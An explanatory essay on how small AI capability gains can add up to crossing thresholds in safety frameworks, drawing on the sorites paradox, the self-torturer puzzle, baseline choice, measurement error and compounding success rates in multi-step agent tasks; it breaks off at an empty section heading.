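# Judging whether many small gains in AI capability add up to crossing a threshold

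## What it means for many small gains to cross a threshold

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve through many gains, most of them modest. One model makes fewer coding mistakes than its predecessor, and the next keeps to a plan for longer. But forecasts, company safety policies and public debate about AI focus on thresholds. A threshold is a stated point in what AI can do, how fast it improves or what effects it has, beyond which the people who set it think AI calls for a different description or response. Examples include general intelligence, dangerous capability and the point where AI starts to speed up AI research.

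Suppose a company employs someone to fix faults in its software and tries each new AI model on the work. The first model writes usable code but loses track of the task after a few steps. The next plans a little better. A later one can run the company's tests and read the results, and the one after that catches more of its own errors. After the sixth release, the job no longer needs a person. That release may have been the smallest improvement, and it could not have replaced the person without the gains from the five before it. Someone who compared each release only with its predecessor would have reported six modest improvements and missed that together they crossed a threshold.

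Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, has described something similar in his customers' work. In R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he said that new releases had gone from doing roughly 20% of a user's tasks to roughly 80%, and that users now had to reorganise their work around them. The figures are impressions, and he did not say at what percentage users have to reorganise.

A capability is what an AI system can do when someone prompts it competently and equips it properly, which may be much more than it usually does. Researchers estimate and compare systems' capabilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. Gains may well continue after that, but detecting them requires another test.

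Scores also depend, sometimes heavily, on the harness, the software around a model that supplies its prompts, tools and memory during a test. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments, with a standard harness, and 99.9% with one that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. If the pass mark had been 90%, the model would have failed with the first harness and passed with the second.

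Developers publish a system card with a model to report their own findings on its capabilities and safety tests. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* includes a commitment to publish such findings with each frontier release, meaning each of its most advanced models. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a disputed term for AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* explains that AI met some older definitions several years ago but still lacks faculties that other definitions treat as essential. Even Brockman called the term a "gray, fuzzy thing" while announcing an AGI era, according to Mondaq's *The Hornet Guide To AGI And AI Risk*.

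### Four kinds of threshold

The simplest threshold is a chosen value of some quantity that tracks capability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human would need. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* proposes halting development once the time horizon passes two months. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, instead proposes capability thresholds based largely on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text.

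A fixed level on a capability scale is the clearest kind of threshold, but nothing about the scale makes one value a better choice than the next. The level may also be only loosely related to the risk people worry about. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Meta, treats capability as an indirect proxy for risk, though a closer one than the amount of computing power.

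Other thresholds require a model to meet all or most of a list of conditions. According to *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Meta's high-risk threshold requires a model to have every "enabling capability" that a threat scenario needs, whereas OpenAI or Anthropic may act when a model has only some of them. For a biological weapons scenario, one such capability is PhD-level expertise in biology. Under a rule that requires every condition, a model that meets nine out of ten can improve for a year without crossing the threshold, then cross it through a minor gain on the tenth. Under a rule that requires only most of the conditions, the model crosses earlier, and there is more room to argue about which conditions count.

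A threshold can also be a rate of progress. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, sets a "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement that can be met in either of two ways. The first is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The second is AI bringing about a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the faster pace, which implies about twenty weeks at the 2024 pace. Because the second test measures speed rather than ability, models that improved at a steady pace could eventually reach any level of ability without meeting it.

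Finally, the line may lie outside the AI system, in an effect on the world. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as an outcome that kills or gravely injures people in the thousands, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The company sets its capability thresholds well before that point, at things a system might do, or help someone do, that would meaningfully raise the risk. (All of these terms come from the version of April 2025. OpenAI was rewriting the policy by August 2026, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.)

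The same gains can cross one threshold and fall short of another. After spending about eleven weeks on Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of the company's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress, while OpenAI's is a factor of five. The estimate is just below Anthropic's threshold and far below OpenAI's, though the comparison is loose because the two companies define progress differently.

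The assessment of that year is different under the other kinds of threshold. METR concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to a summary by the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). AI with that limitation is well short of a superhuman research scientist. Faster research is also not a severe harm in itself, though it may lead to one.

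Conversely, an effect can arrive with hardly any change in the level of capability. One Useful Thing's 2024 essay *Gradually, then Suddenly* gives the example of digital cameras, which were a niche product until their resolution roughly matched a typical Polaroid's and then took over the market within a couple of years. Its AI example is Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored about the same as OpenAI's GPT-4o on many benchmarks. Claude's feature for running small programs did less than one OpenAI had offered for over a year, but it was quicker and easier to use, which was enough to cross a threshold of use for the essay's writer. This is one user's experience, but the mechanism is plausible, and a capability score would not have shown it.

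### Whether a boundary exists, and whether anyone can see it in time

People who ask whether AI has crossed a threshold often treat three separate questions as one: whether the threshold exists, whether anyone can measure where a system stands relative to it, and whether they can measure this early enough to act.

Some thresholds exist only because someone chooses them. OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of an expert workshop, opens with the example of deciding how many hot days make a heatwave. Participants held that AI thresholds likewise involve value judgements, because setting them means deciding how safe is safe enough. Ben Goertzel, one of the first researchers to describe their work as AGI, told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point". Other thresholds exist without anyone choosing them. Camera buyers, for example, changed their behaviour once digital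 pictures were good enough. Effects can change abruptly in this way even where the capability behind them rises smoothly. A level on a scale is more often a decision, and the people who make it may admit this. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) quotes Anthropic as "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold".

Even when people agree on a threshold, they may be unable to measure whether it has been crossed. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that, for its rate threshold, OpenAI gives no working definition of a generational improvement, no way of equating progress across releases and no number for "several months". Two honest analysts could therefore look at the same releases and disagree about whether the threshold had been crossed.

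Measuring a gain also requires a baseline. An evaluator using a fixed baseline compares every new system with the same reference system, while one using a rolling baseline compares each system only with its immediate predecessor. Suppose each release is 8% better than the last on some measure, and a policy calls for new safeguards after a gain of 50%. The policy never takes effect if the baseline is rolling, but if it is fixed, the policy takes effect at the sixth release, which is about 59% better than the baseline.

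A similar problem arises in safety policies. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls it "risk creep" when several models each add too little risk to count as new, while the total keeps growing. According to that survey, Anthropic first assessed a model, before safeguards, against a fixed 2023 baseline, while Microsoft compared a model with the tools currently available. Fixed baselines also have drawbacks. A developer that keeps to one may fall behind rivals with weaker safeguards, and some threats change for reasons unrelated to AI.

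Even a good measurement can come too late. OpenAI calls its rate test a lagging indicator. If "several months" means three, a developer at five times the 2024 pace will have made fifteen months' worth of 2024 progress before the test is met.

Outsiders can detect a change even later. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi concedes that, based on Anthropic's public models alone, one could argue that the rate of progress had not changed apart from a single step. The case for a lasting acceleration relies on models the company has not released. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Insiders may therefore be able to judge when a change happened before regulators have enough evidence to ask about it.

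Answering this question takes several kinds of evidence. Conceptual argument can settle whether a boundary must be sharp to be real. Mathematical models and experiments on AI abilities can show how steady gains might produce an abrupt change, and whether a jump comes from the system or from how it is scored. A composite index, which combines a system's scores on many benchmarks into one number, helps measure the level of capability, and trend-break tests help detect lasting changes in its growth rate. Psychological experiments can show how well people notice gradual change. Developers' recorded decisions show how they handled ambiguous results when they had to choose, and public claims, expert panels and forecasts show how far observers agree that a threshold has been crossed.

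### Declaring a crossing too early, noticing it too late

People can misjudge whether a threshold has been crossed by declaring a crossing that has not happened or by noticing a real one too late to act on it. The Frontier Model Forum presents "if-then" thresholds, which tie a safeguard to a capability in advance, as protection against both premature spending on safeguards and delay. They can provide that protection only if someone correctly judges whether the capability has been reached.

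When many separate results arrive together, it is easy to declare too early that a threshold has been crossed. In November 2026, VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* announced that "the threshold has clearly been crossed". Over the previous ten days, AI had reportedly helped to produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a candidate framework for quantum gravity and several other results. The article acknowledged in the same sentence that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. Whether the announcement was premature depends on how well the results hold up and which threshold the writer meant.

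A forecaster who calls a crossing too soon loses credibility, and people take the next warning less seriously. A developer can lose much more. If OpenAI finds that a model is Critical, the 2025 policy requires it to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards, and the company says that its pause in September 2026 came at "a real competitive cost". Regulators who act on a false alarm burden firms needlessly and find it harder to act the next time. The public waits longer for useful products. Investors can lose as well. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, quoted in R&D World, describes the belief that AGI is close as a trillion-dollar bet.

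A forecaster who notices too late that a threshold has been crossed suffers little harm. By thezvi's account, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and someone in that position can simply revise the estimate. A developer that notices late may find that it has been running a dangerous model without the security the model required. Regulators who notice late end up writing rules after the damage, which is part of the case for gaining time in advance. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for slowing AI development enough to steer it. His proposals include a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before developers use a powerful new model to build its successor, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports. In the same article, Representative Greg Casar calls for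 a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control.

The public would be harmed most if a developer recognized a dangerous capability too late. They would suffer the deaths and losses in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, yet they have no part in interpreting the test results. A developer that judges its own model bears all the losses from a false alarm immediately, but shares the harm from a missed danger with everyone else. Even a conscientious company therefore has some reason to be late in declaring that a model is dangerous. The incentive is probably the opposite for AGI, since announcing it early may attract customers and capital and doesn't oblige the company to halt anything.

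## Arguments about vague boundaries and small steps

A developer that would rather not declare a new model dangerous can argue that it is only slightly better than the last one, and that since nobody thought the last one was dangerous, the new one isn't either. The developer can repeat this argument for every release, however capable the models become, so it must be flawed, even though it seems reasonable for any single release. Philosophers have known arguments of this form since ancient Greece.

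### The heap and the hundredth model

The original version concerns a heap of grain. Scholars usually credit it to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), and its name comes from the Greek word for heap. The argument runs:

- One grain of wheat does not make a heap.
- If one grain does not make a heap, then two grains do not.
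- If two grains do not make a heap, then three grains do not.
- The premises continue in this way up to the last: if 999,999 grains do not make a heap, then a million do not.
- Therefore, a million grains do not make a heap.

The argument uses only one rule of logic, which is that "P" and "if P, then Q" together imply "Q". Every premise looks true, yet the conclusion is false. The argument also works in reverse. If a million grains make a heap, then so do 999,999, and after enough steps, so does one.

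In a hypothetical series of a hundred AI models, each is slightly more capable than the one before. The first can barely finish a sentence, and the hundredth matches skilled people at every cognitive task.

- Model 1 is not AGI.
- If model 1 is not AGI, then model 2 is not.
- The premises continue up to the last: if model 99 is not AGI, then model 100 is not.
- Therefore, model 100 is not AGI.

An enthusiast can start from the claim that the last model is AGI, work backwards, and conclude that model 1 was AGI too. Since the same reasoning supports both conclusions, the small gap between two neighbouring models is poor evidence for either.

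Both versions rely on what philosophers call tolerance, the idea that a small enough difference never changes whether a word applies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* explains that tolerance seems plausible for vague words, meaning those with borderline cases. The paradox also needs a series of cases ordered along a single scale, with only slight differences between neighbours and clear cases at both ends.

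AI models meet these conditions only partly. Some releases are large jumps, and a large enough jump could go from a model that clearly isn't AGI to one that clearly is, with no borderline model between them. Models also can't always be ranked in a single order, because one may be better at mathematics and another at long projects. The paradox is most troublesome where progress is smooth and people agree on how to measure it.

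### Three answers to the paradox

*Vagueness* (Mahtani, 2018) lists epistemicism, supervaluationism and degree theories among the most popular accounts of vague words. All of them reject tolerance as a general rule, but they differ on what happens at the boundary.

Epistemicists, including Timothy Williamson, hold that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can locate. On this view, some release in the series is the first AGI, and the premise that links it to its predecessor is false. The claim "this model is AGI" is either true or false of every model, including borderline ones. But someone who makes the claim about a model near the boundary doesn't know that it is true, and can be right only by luck. Williamson argues that this is because inexact knowledge needs a margin for error, so people can know that a model is AGI only if slightly weaker models are AGI too. If he is right,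 nobody could recognise the first AGI when it appeared, and people would have to wait until models were far enough past the boundary.

The main objection is that something has to determine where the boundary lies. Williamson answers that the way people use a word fixes its boundary, but nobody can work out how. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even epistemicists admit that their theory is hard to believe. It is especially hard to believe for "AGI", because the term has a short history and people use it in conflicting ways.

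Supervaluationists, including Kit Fine, think that nobody has settled exactly where the boundary lies. There are many acceptable ways to draw it, all of which get the clear cases right. A claim is true if it holds on every acceptable way of drawing the boundary, false if it fails on every one, and otherwise neither. Suppose the acceptable definitions of AGI put the first AGI anywhere from model 60 to model 80. Then "this model is AGI" is true of model 85, false of model 50, and neither true nor false of model 70. A company that announced AGI with model 70 would have picked one acceptable definition and ignored the rest.

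Because every acceptable definition makes some release the first AGI, this theory implies that some release was the first. Oddly, it also implies that this is not true of any particular release. Supervaluationists reply that there would be a sharp boundary only if it were true of a particular release, but critics think this reply abandons the ordinary meaning of "some". The word "acceptable" is also vague. People who disagree about whether AGI must be able to learn an unfamiliar job will also disagree about which definitions to count, and supervaluationism provides no way to settle that disagreement.

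Degree theorists hold that truth, like baldness, comes in degrees. Suppose "this model is not AGI" is completely true of model 1 and becomes 0.01 less true with each release. In the logic that degree theorists commonly use, due to Jan Łukasiewicz, if the second part of an if-then statement is less true than the first, the statement falls short of full truth by the difference. The premise "if model 1 is not AGI, then model 2 is not AGI" is therefore 0.99 true, as is each later premise, which is why none of them looks wrong. Over the 99 steps to model 100, however, the losses add up to 0.99, so the conclusion that model 100 is not AGI is only 0.01 true. On this view, the announcement "this model is AGI" might be 0.6 true, and it would be better to ask how true the claim is now than whether AGI has arrived.

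Critics ask what makes the figure 0.6 rather than 0.5, and what it means for a sentence to be partly true. They also point out that many vague words depend on several qualities. If two reddish patches differ in hue, brightness and saturation, there may be no fact about which is redder. The same could be true of two models with different strengths. A single degree of "being AGI" would then hide a choice about how much each strength counts.

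Another account, by Diana Raffman, focuses on the person who classifies the cases. Someone who goes through a series one step at a time eventually switches from one word to its opposite. Raffman suggests that the person then also becomes willing to apply the new word to the few cases they have just classified the other way. An observer who calls no model AGI until model 70 might then say that model 68 was AGI too. Critics object that this explains how people respond to the paradox but doesn't solve it. Still, if Raffman is right about the behaviour, people will tend to date the crossing of a threshold earlier in retrospect than they did at the time.

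### Differences too small to notice

The mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce studied a related problem without relying on vague words. Economists generally assumed that indifference is transitive, meaning that someone who is indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, is also indifferent between A and C. In *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, Luce (1956) dropped the assumption because people cannot perceive very small differences in how much they like things.

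His example, reported in Suzuki's *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic* (2010), involves 401 cups of coffee. The first contains one cube of sugar, each later cup contains a hundredth of a cube more than the one before, and the last contains five cubes. A person who prefers coffee with one cube to coffee with five will be indifferent between any two neighbouring cups, but not between the first and the last.

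Luce called the resulting pattern of preferences a semiorder. Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes later proved that preferences over a finite set of options form a semiorder if and only if each option can be given a value *u*, with a fixed margin δ, so that a person prefers *x* to *y* exactly when *u*(*x*) > *u*(*y*) + δ. The person is indifferent between options whose values differ by δ or less. If the margin in the coffee example is a fifth of a cube, the person cannot tell the first cup from any of the next twenty, but can tell it from the one after those.

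That last comparison also reveals a difference between two neighbouring cups. The twenty-first and twenty-second cups taste the same side by side, but only the twenty-second tastes different from the first. Comparing each cup with a distant reference point can therefore detect a change that comparing neighbours misses.

AI evaluations have a similar problem, caused by measurement error rather than the limits of taste. Suppose a developer tests an original model and then ten releases, each of which scores 1.5 points higher than the one before. The standard error of the difference between any two models' scores, a measure of how far chance is likely to move that difference, is 2 points. Analysts divide the difference by its standard error to get *z*, and conventionally call the result significant if *z* is above about 1.96. If there were no real difference between the models, chance would produce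 a gap that large, in either direction, only about 5% of the time.

| Release | Gain over predecessor | *z* | Gain over original model | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 4.5 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 15.0 | 7.5 |

An analyst who compared each release only with the previous one would report "no significant change" ten times in a row. With a fixed baseline, the analyst would find a significant gain at the third release and an unmistakable one by the tenth, because the gain grows with the number of releases between two models while the standard error doesn't.

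The rolling comparisons still contain useful information if the analyst keeps the numbers. Adding up the ten gains gives 15 points. If the developer tested each model once and reused the score, the sum is the last score minus the first, with the same standard error of 2. If it retested both models for every comparison, the standard error of the sum rises to about 6.3 and *z* falls to about 2.4, which is much weaker evidence but still significant. Recording "not significant" as "no change" and discarding the number is the serious mistake.

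Developers' rules on when accumulated changes require a new assessment address this problem. OpenAI's threshold for the rate of self-improvement avoids it by always comparing against the same reference period, 2024. But a fixed baseline shows only how much has changed. A *z* of 7.5 means the 15-point gain is almost certainly real, but it doesn't show whether 15 points is enough to make a model dangerous.

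### The self-torturer

Even someone who can see the whole series of steps may find it hard to stop. In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, the philosopher Warren Quinn (1990) imagines a man who agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and he cannot feel the difference between one setting and the next. Each week he may try out different settings, after which the dial returns to its previous position. He then chooses whether to stay there or receive $10,000 for moving up one setting. Once he moves up, he can never move back down.

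Each week, taking the money seems reasonable because he will feel no worse. But at setting 1,000 he is in such pain that he would give back all $10 million to turn the device off. His preferences therefore run in a circle. He prefers setting 1 to setting 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1,000, but he prefers 0 to 1,000. Quinn thought most people are in a similar position. In a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013), he mentions one more bite of food and one more puff of a cigarette.

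Quinn's solution is for the man to choose a reasonable stopping point at the start and keep to it unless he gets new information. He can find one by comparing settings far enough apart to feel different, instead of neighbouring ones. *The Problem of Self-Torture* (White, 2015) illustrates the philosopher Erik Carlson's version of this method with steps of 50. If the man prefers 300 to every lower setting on this coarser scale, but finds 350 worse than one of them, he should plan to stop at 300.

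When he reaches 300, setting 301 would feel the same and pay another $10,000, so it is unclear why an old plan should stop him. Tenenbaum and Raffman press this kind of objection in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*. They imagine someone who plans to stop at 25, changes her mind and stops at 26, and they ask what she did wrong. White raises a different problem. A man who drifted all the way to 1,000 without ever making a plan has surely made a mistake, but it can't be that he broke a plan.

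White therefore proposes that the man act as if he had started with a reasonable plan, whether or not he did. He may move up only if the move could have been part of such a plan. The man's mistake is to judge each setting against "the shifting baseline of its immediate predecessor" instead of comparing it with all the earlier settings, including 0. This advice applies the earlier argument for a fixed baseline to the man's choices.

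For AI policy, White's version has an advantage over Quinn's because it also applies to a developer that never wrote down a threshold. But the rule holds only if the person could have foreseen the situation well enough to plan for it, and if nothing relevant has changed unexpectedly since. The self-torturer can try setting 1,000 before he decides anything, but a developer cannot try out a model several generations ahead. The developer will therefore sometimes have good reason to revise a threshold, though it can also claim to have a good reason when it doesn't.

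Tenenbaum and Raffman's solution treats living a fairly pain-free life as a "vague project", one that no single act completes or ruins. The man is irrational if he never stops, even though none of his individual choices need be irrational. Because he must stop somewhere to succeed, he is permitted to refuse the money at some point, even if taking it would be better considered alone. White objects that the theory doesn't explain when this permission applies. A philosopher whose office is near a leaking nuclear plant must type at some point to finish an article, but that doesn't make it reasonable to stay and type today.

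Other philosophers deny that every step is reasonable. Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy imagine that the man tries the settings many times, in varying order, and describes the pain each time. He might call one setting "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time and the next 4% of the time. He couldn't feel the difference on any single trial, but it would show up in the records, so he should expect slightly more pain at the higher setting. At some point the expected pain will outweigh $10,000. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that he may care only about how he feels now, and that a similar puzzle arises without any hidden difference. If each cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer, a smoker faces an identical choice every time, and smoking doesn't stop being worthwhile at any particular cigarette.

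Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, argues that the self-torturer puzzle is a sorites paradox about whether one more step is worth the money. As with the heap, the claim that another step is always worthwhile is false at some point, though that point may be unknowable or indeterminate. Elson illustrates this with a model in which each setting adds five units of benefit from money, while the total harm from pain is roughly 1.333 raised to the power of the setting. The tenth step adds about 4.4 units of harm and is worth taking, but the eleventh adds about 5.9 and is not. Someone who looked only at how small each step was would miss this change.

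This seems the most convincing reply if money and pain can be measured on one scale. If a series of steps does more harm than good overall, the average step does too, so at least one step must be a mistake. Portmore, in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, argues instead that a step can satisfy the man's preferences better than staying put and still not be what he ought to do.

The same reasoning can also stop people from starting a task. Elson discusses Richard Tuck's example of a shepherd who wants to build a cairn, a pile of stones that marks a route, before nightfall. One stone never makes the difference between a cairn and a few loose stones, so he can always put off picking up the next. In Elson's version, a cairn needs exactly 15 stones, each stone takes half an hour and the shepherd has ten hours. He can safely wait for two and a half hours, but if he waits another half-hour,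 he can't finish. A developer that puts off its safeguards one release at a time faces the same problem, except that it doesn't know how much work the safeguards need or how much time it has.

### Whether a vague boundary makes every line arbitrary

Some cases can be clear even when others are borderline, so the lack of an important difference between model 70 and model 71 doesn't show that any threshold is arbitrary or pointless. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* gives the example of vehicles. People disagree about whether an elevator is a vehicle, and the same person may answer differently on different occasions, but a car is clearly one. Similarly, model 1 clearly isn't AGI and model 100 clearly is, even if nobody can agree about model 70.

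The law often sets exact cutoffs for vague concepts. Many countries set the age of majority at 18, although nobody becomes mature overnight. The exact number is partly arbitrary, since legislators could reasonably have chosen 17 or 19, but not 5 or 50. In the supervaluationists' terms, the law adopts one acceptable way of drawing the line. A fixed age is unfair to some mature 17-year-olds, but everyone knows the rule in advance and officials don't have to judge each person's maturity. It also blocks the argument that one day can't matter, which would otherwise apply equally to someone a day younger.

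A regulator can have good reasons to choose one point in the doubtful range over another. If missing a dangerous capability would be much worse than a false alarm, the regulator should set the threshold near the lower end of the range, at model 60 rather than model 80 in the series of a hundred models.

The comparison with age is limited because AI capability has many dimensions, while age is a single number that a birth certificate can establish. Capability scores also depend on the harness used in testing. In addition, developers often write the thresholds that apply to their own models, whereas minors don't set the age of majority.

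A threshold for AI therefore needs a rule for handling measurement error as well as a number. If the difference between two independent, equally noisy scores has a standard error of 2 points, each score has a standard error of about 1.4. A model exactly at the threshold then has an even chance of scoring below it. A developer that acted on any score no more than 2.8 points below the threshold would reduce the chance of missing such a model to about 2%, but would also get more false alarms about models still short of the threshold.

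## Models and experiments on how steady gains produce a sudden ability

The hundred models in the last section improved by small, even amounts, but their usefulness might not have risen as evenly. A software agent that completes 31 of the 32 steps in a job hasn't finished it, and may have saved little work if someone has to find and fix the missing step. Simple arithmetic shows how agents can improve steadily at individual steps for years without being able to finish a whole task, then become able to finish it over a few releases.

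### When every step has to succeed

Suppose a task needs *n* steps, each succeeds with probability *p*, and a single failure ruins the task. The chance that the first two steps both succeed is *p* × *p*, the chance for the first three is *p* × *p* × *p*, and the chance for the whole task is *p*ⁿ. For a task of 32 steps, this product model gives:

| Success rate per step | Average number of steps right, if tested separately | Success rate on the whole task |
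|---|---|---|
| 90% | 28.8 | 3% |
| 95% | 30.4 | 19% |
| 98% | 31.4 | 52% |
| 99% | 31.7 | 72% |

A benchmark that tested each step separately would show a gain of nine percentage points from the first row to the last and would look nearly saturated by the end. Over the same rows, the agent goes from almost never finishing the task to finishing it nearly three times in four. A small gain also adds more when the step success rate is already high. Raising that rate from 90% to 91% adds about 1.5 points to the success rate on the whole task, while raising it from 98% to 99% adds 20.

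In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange the formula to find how many steps a model can complete at a chosen success rate *s*. The answer is ln(*s*)/ln(*p*). At a success rate of 50%, a model can complete about 7 steps if it gets 90% of steps right, 69 if it gets 99% right, and 693 if it gets 99.9% right. Improving from 97.9% to 98.9% per step is enough to double the length from 32 steps to 64. Sinha and colleagues conclude that benchmarks of short questions can make progress look slower than it is.

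How sudden the change looks depends on how fast the error rate falls. If the error rate starts at 10% per step and halves at regular intervals, success on the 32-step task rises from 3% to 19%, 44%, 67% and 82%. One halving earlier, when the error rate was 20%, success was below 0.1%. The rise takes about four halvings. Success on a longer task doesn't rise more steeply, because doubling the number of steps mostly delays the same curve by one halving. On this model, a "sudden" rise is spread over several releases after a long wait. If a single release takes a model from never completing a task to usually completing it, either the release was unusually large or something besides steady compounding contributed.

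### Errors that spread and errors that agents repair

The model assumes that every step is equally reliable, that earlier steps don't affect later ones, and that nobody repairs a mistake. Sinha and colleagues state these assumptions and test how well they hold. They gave language models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers. At each turn, the language model looked up a word and added its number to a running total, so the task required no planning or outside knowledge. Qwen3-32B, the best performer in this experiment, was almost perfect on the first turn, yet its chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant success rate of 99% per turn, that chance would have taken 69 turns to fall below 50%.

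The models' answers had become less accurate as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with a mixture of right and wrong ones. The more wrong answers a model's history contained, the less accurate it was at turn 100. Larger models had the same problem, but models trained to reason before answering did not.

This effect, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning, makes further mistakes more likely after the first, so it matters only in tasks where recovery from an error is possible. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) argues that positively correlated errors make long tasks exponentially harder. That seems wrong if the average success rate per step stays the same. Suppose a task has 32 steps, the average success rate per step is 95%, and all the errors fall in the same 5% of runs. The other 95% of runs are flawless, whereas only 19% would be if errors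 were independent. A decline in reliability over the course of a task does lower the success rate, and may explain the steep fall that *Beyond pass@1* reports.

An agent finishes long tasks more often if it can repair its own errors. If it errs on 5% of steps but repairs a third of those errors before they do damage, its effective success rate per step is about 96.7%, and its success rate on a 32-step task rises from 19% to 34%. If it repairs four errors in five, the effective rate is 99% and it finishes the task 72% of the time. A developer could therefore make a model more likely to finish long tasks by training it to notice and fix its mistakes, even if it made just as many.

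Measured recovery rates leave plenty of room for this. On web tasks, *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that agents recovered without help from about a third of their errors (66 of 201). *ReflectPO* (2026) found that a small model, Qwen3-8B, later recovered from only 19% of its erroneous steps, as judged by another AI model. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to read the full records of 95 failed runs. The original error typically came 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Since the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often agents recover, but it suggests that many failing agents already had the information they needed to recover.

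### A constant risk of failure

Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies the same idea to time instead of steps. His model uses a hazard rate, the chance that an agent fails in the next minute of a task if it hasn't failed so far. As in METR's time horizons, the minutes are human working time. If the hazard rate is constant, an agent's 50% time horizon is its half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent that succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks would then succeed on 25% of two-hour tasks.

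Ord's model predicts that an agent's 80% time horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon, because ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) is 0.32. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. But METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, while a constant hazard implies about three times. Agents therefore did worse on short tasks than their half-lives would suggest.

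Hamilton (2026) refitted the data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard rise or fall as a task goes on. The probability of success on a task of length *t* is exp[−(*t*/λ)^κ], where λ sets the scale and κ the shape. The hazard is constant if κ is 1 and falls if κ is below 1. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for humans. Ord accepted the result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and dropped the assumption of a constant hazard.

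He may have conceded too soon, because the average hazard can appear to fall even when the hazard within every task is constant. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a constant 1% chance of failing per minute, and half are hard, with a constant 10% chance. The average hazard starts at 5.5% per minute. If the tasks take an hour, the agent completes about 55% of the easy ones and almost none of the hard ones. By the end of the hour, nearly all the surviving attempts are on easy tasks, so the average hazard is close to 1%.

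Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a curve like METR's can never rule out a hazard that rises within tasks, and proposes testing agents on the same task repeatedly. If the hazard is constant within each task, an agent is as likely to complete a task in both of two attempts as it is to complete a task twice as long in one attempt. Success in both attempts is less likely than success on the longer task if the hazard falls, and more likely if it rises.

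Zhao found no evidence of a falling hazard in METR's data. In an earlier data release, the runs of the five strongest models were evidence against one. The results from the later release were weaker and depended on how METR had estimated human times. The method also relies on assumptions that can't be checked against the data, such as that longer tasks aren't inherently harder per minute.

These disagreements matter most for work that demands high reliability. Ord notes that the Weibull curve and METR's curve fit the available data about equally well, but the task length for 99% success is one-twentieth as long on the Weibull curve. Knowing when an agent will succeed half the time therefore doesn't help much to predict when someone could safely leave it unsupervised.

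### Bottlenecks and alternative routes

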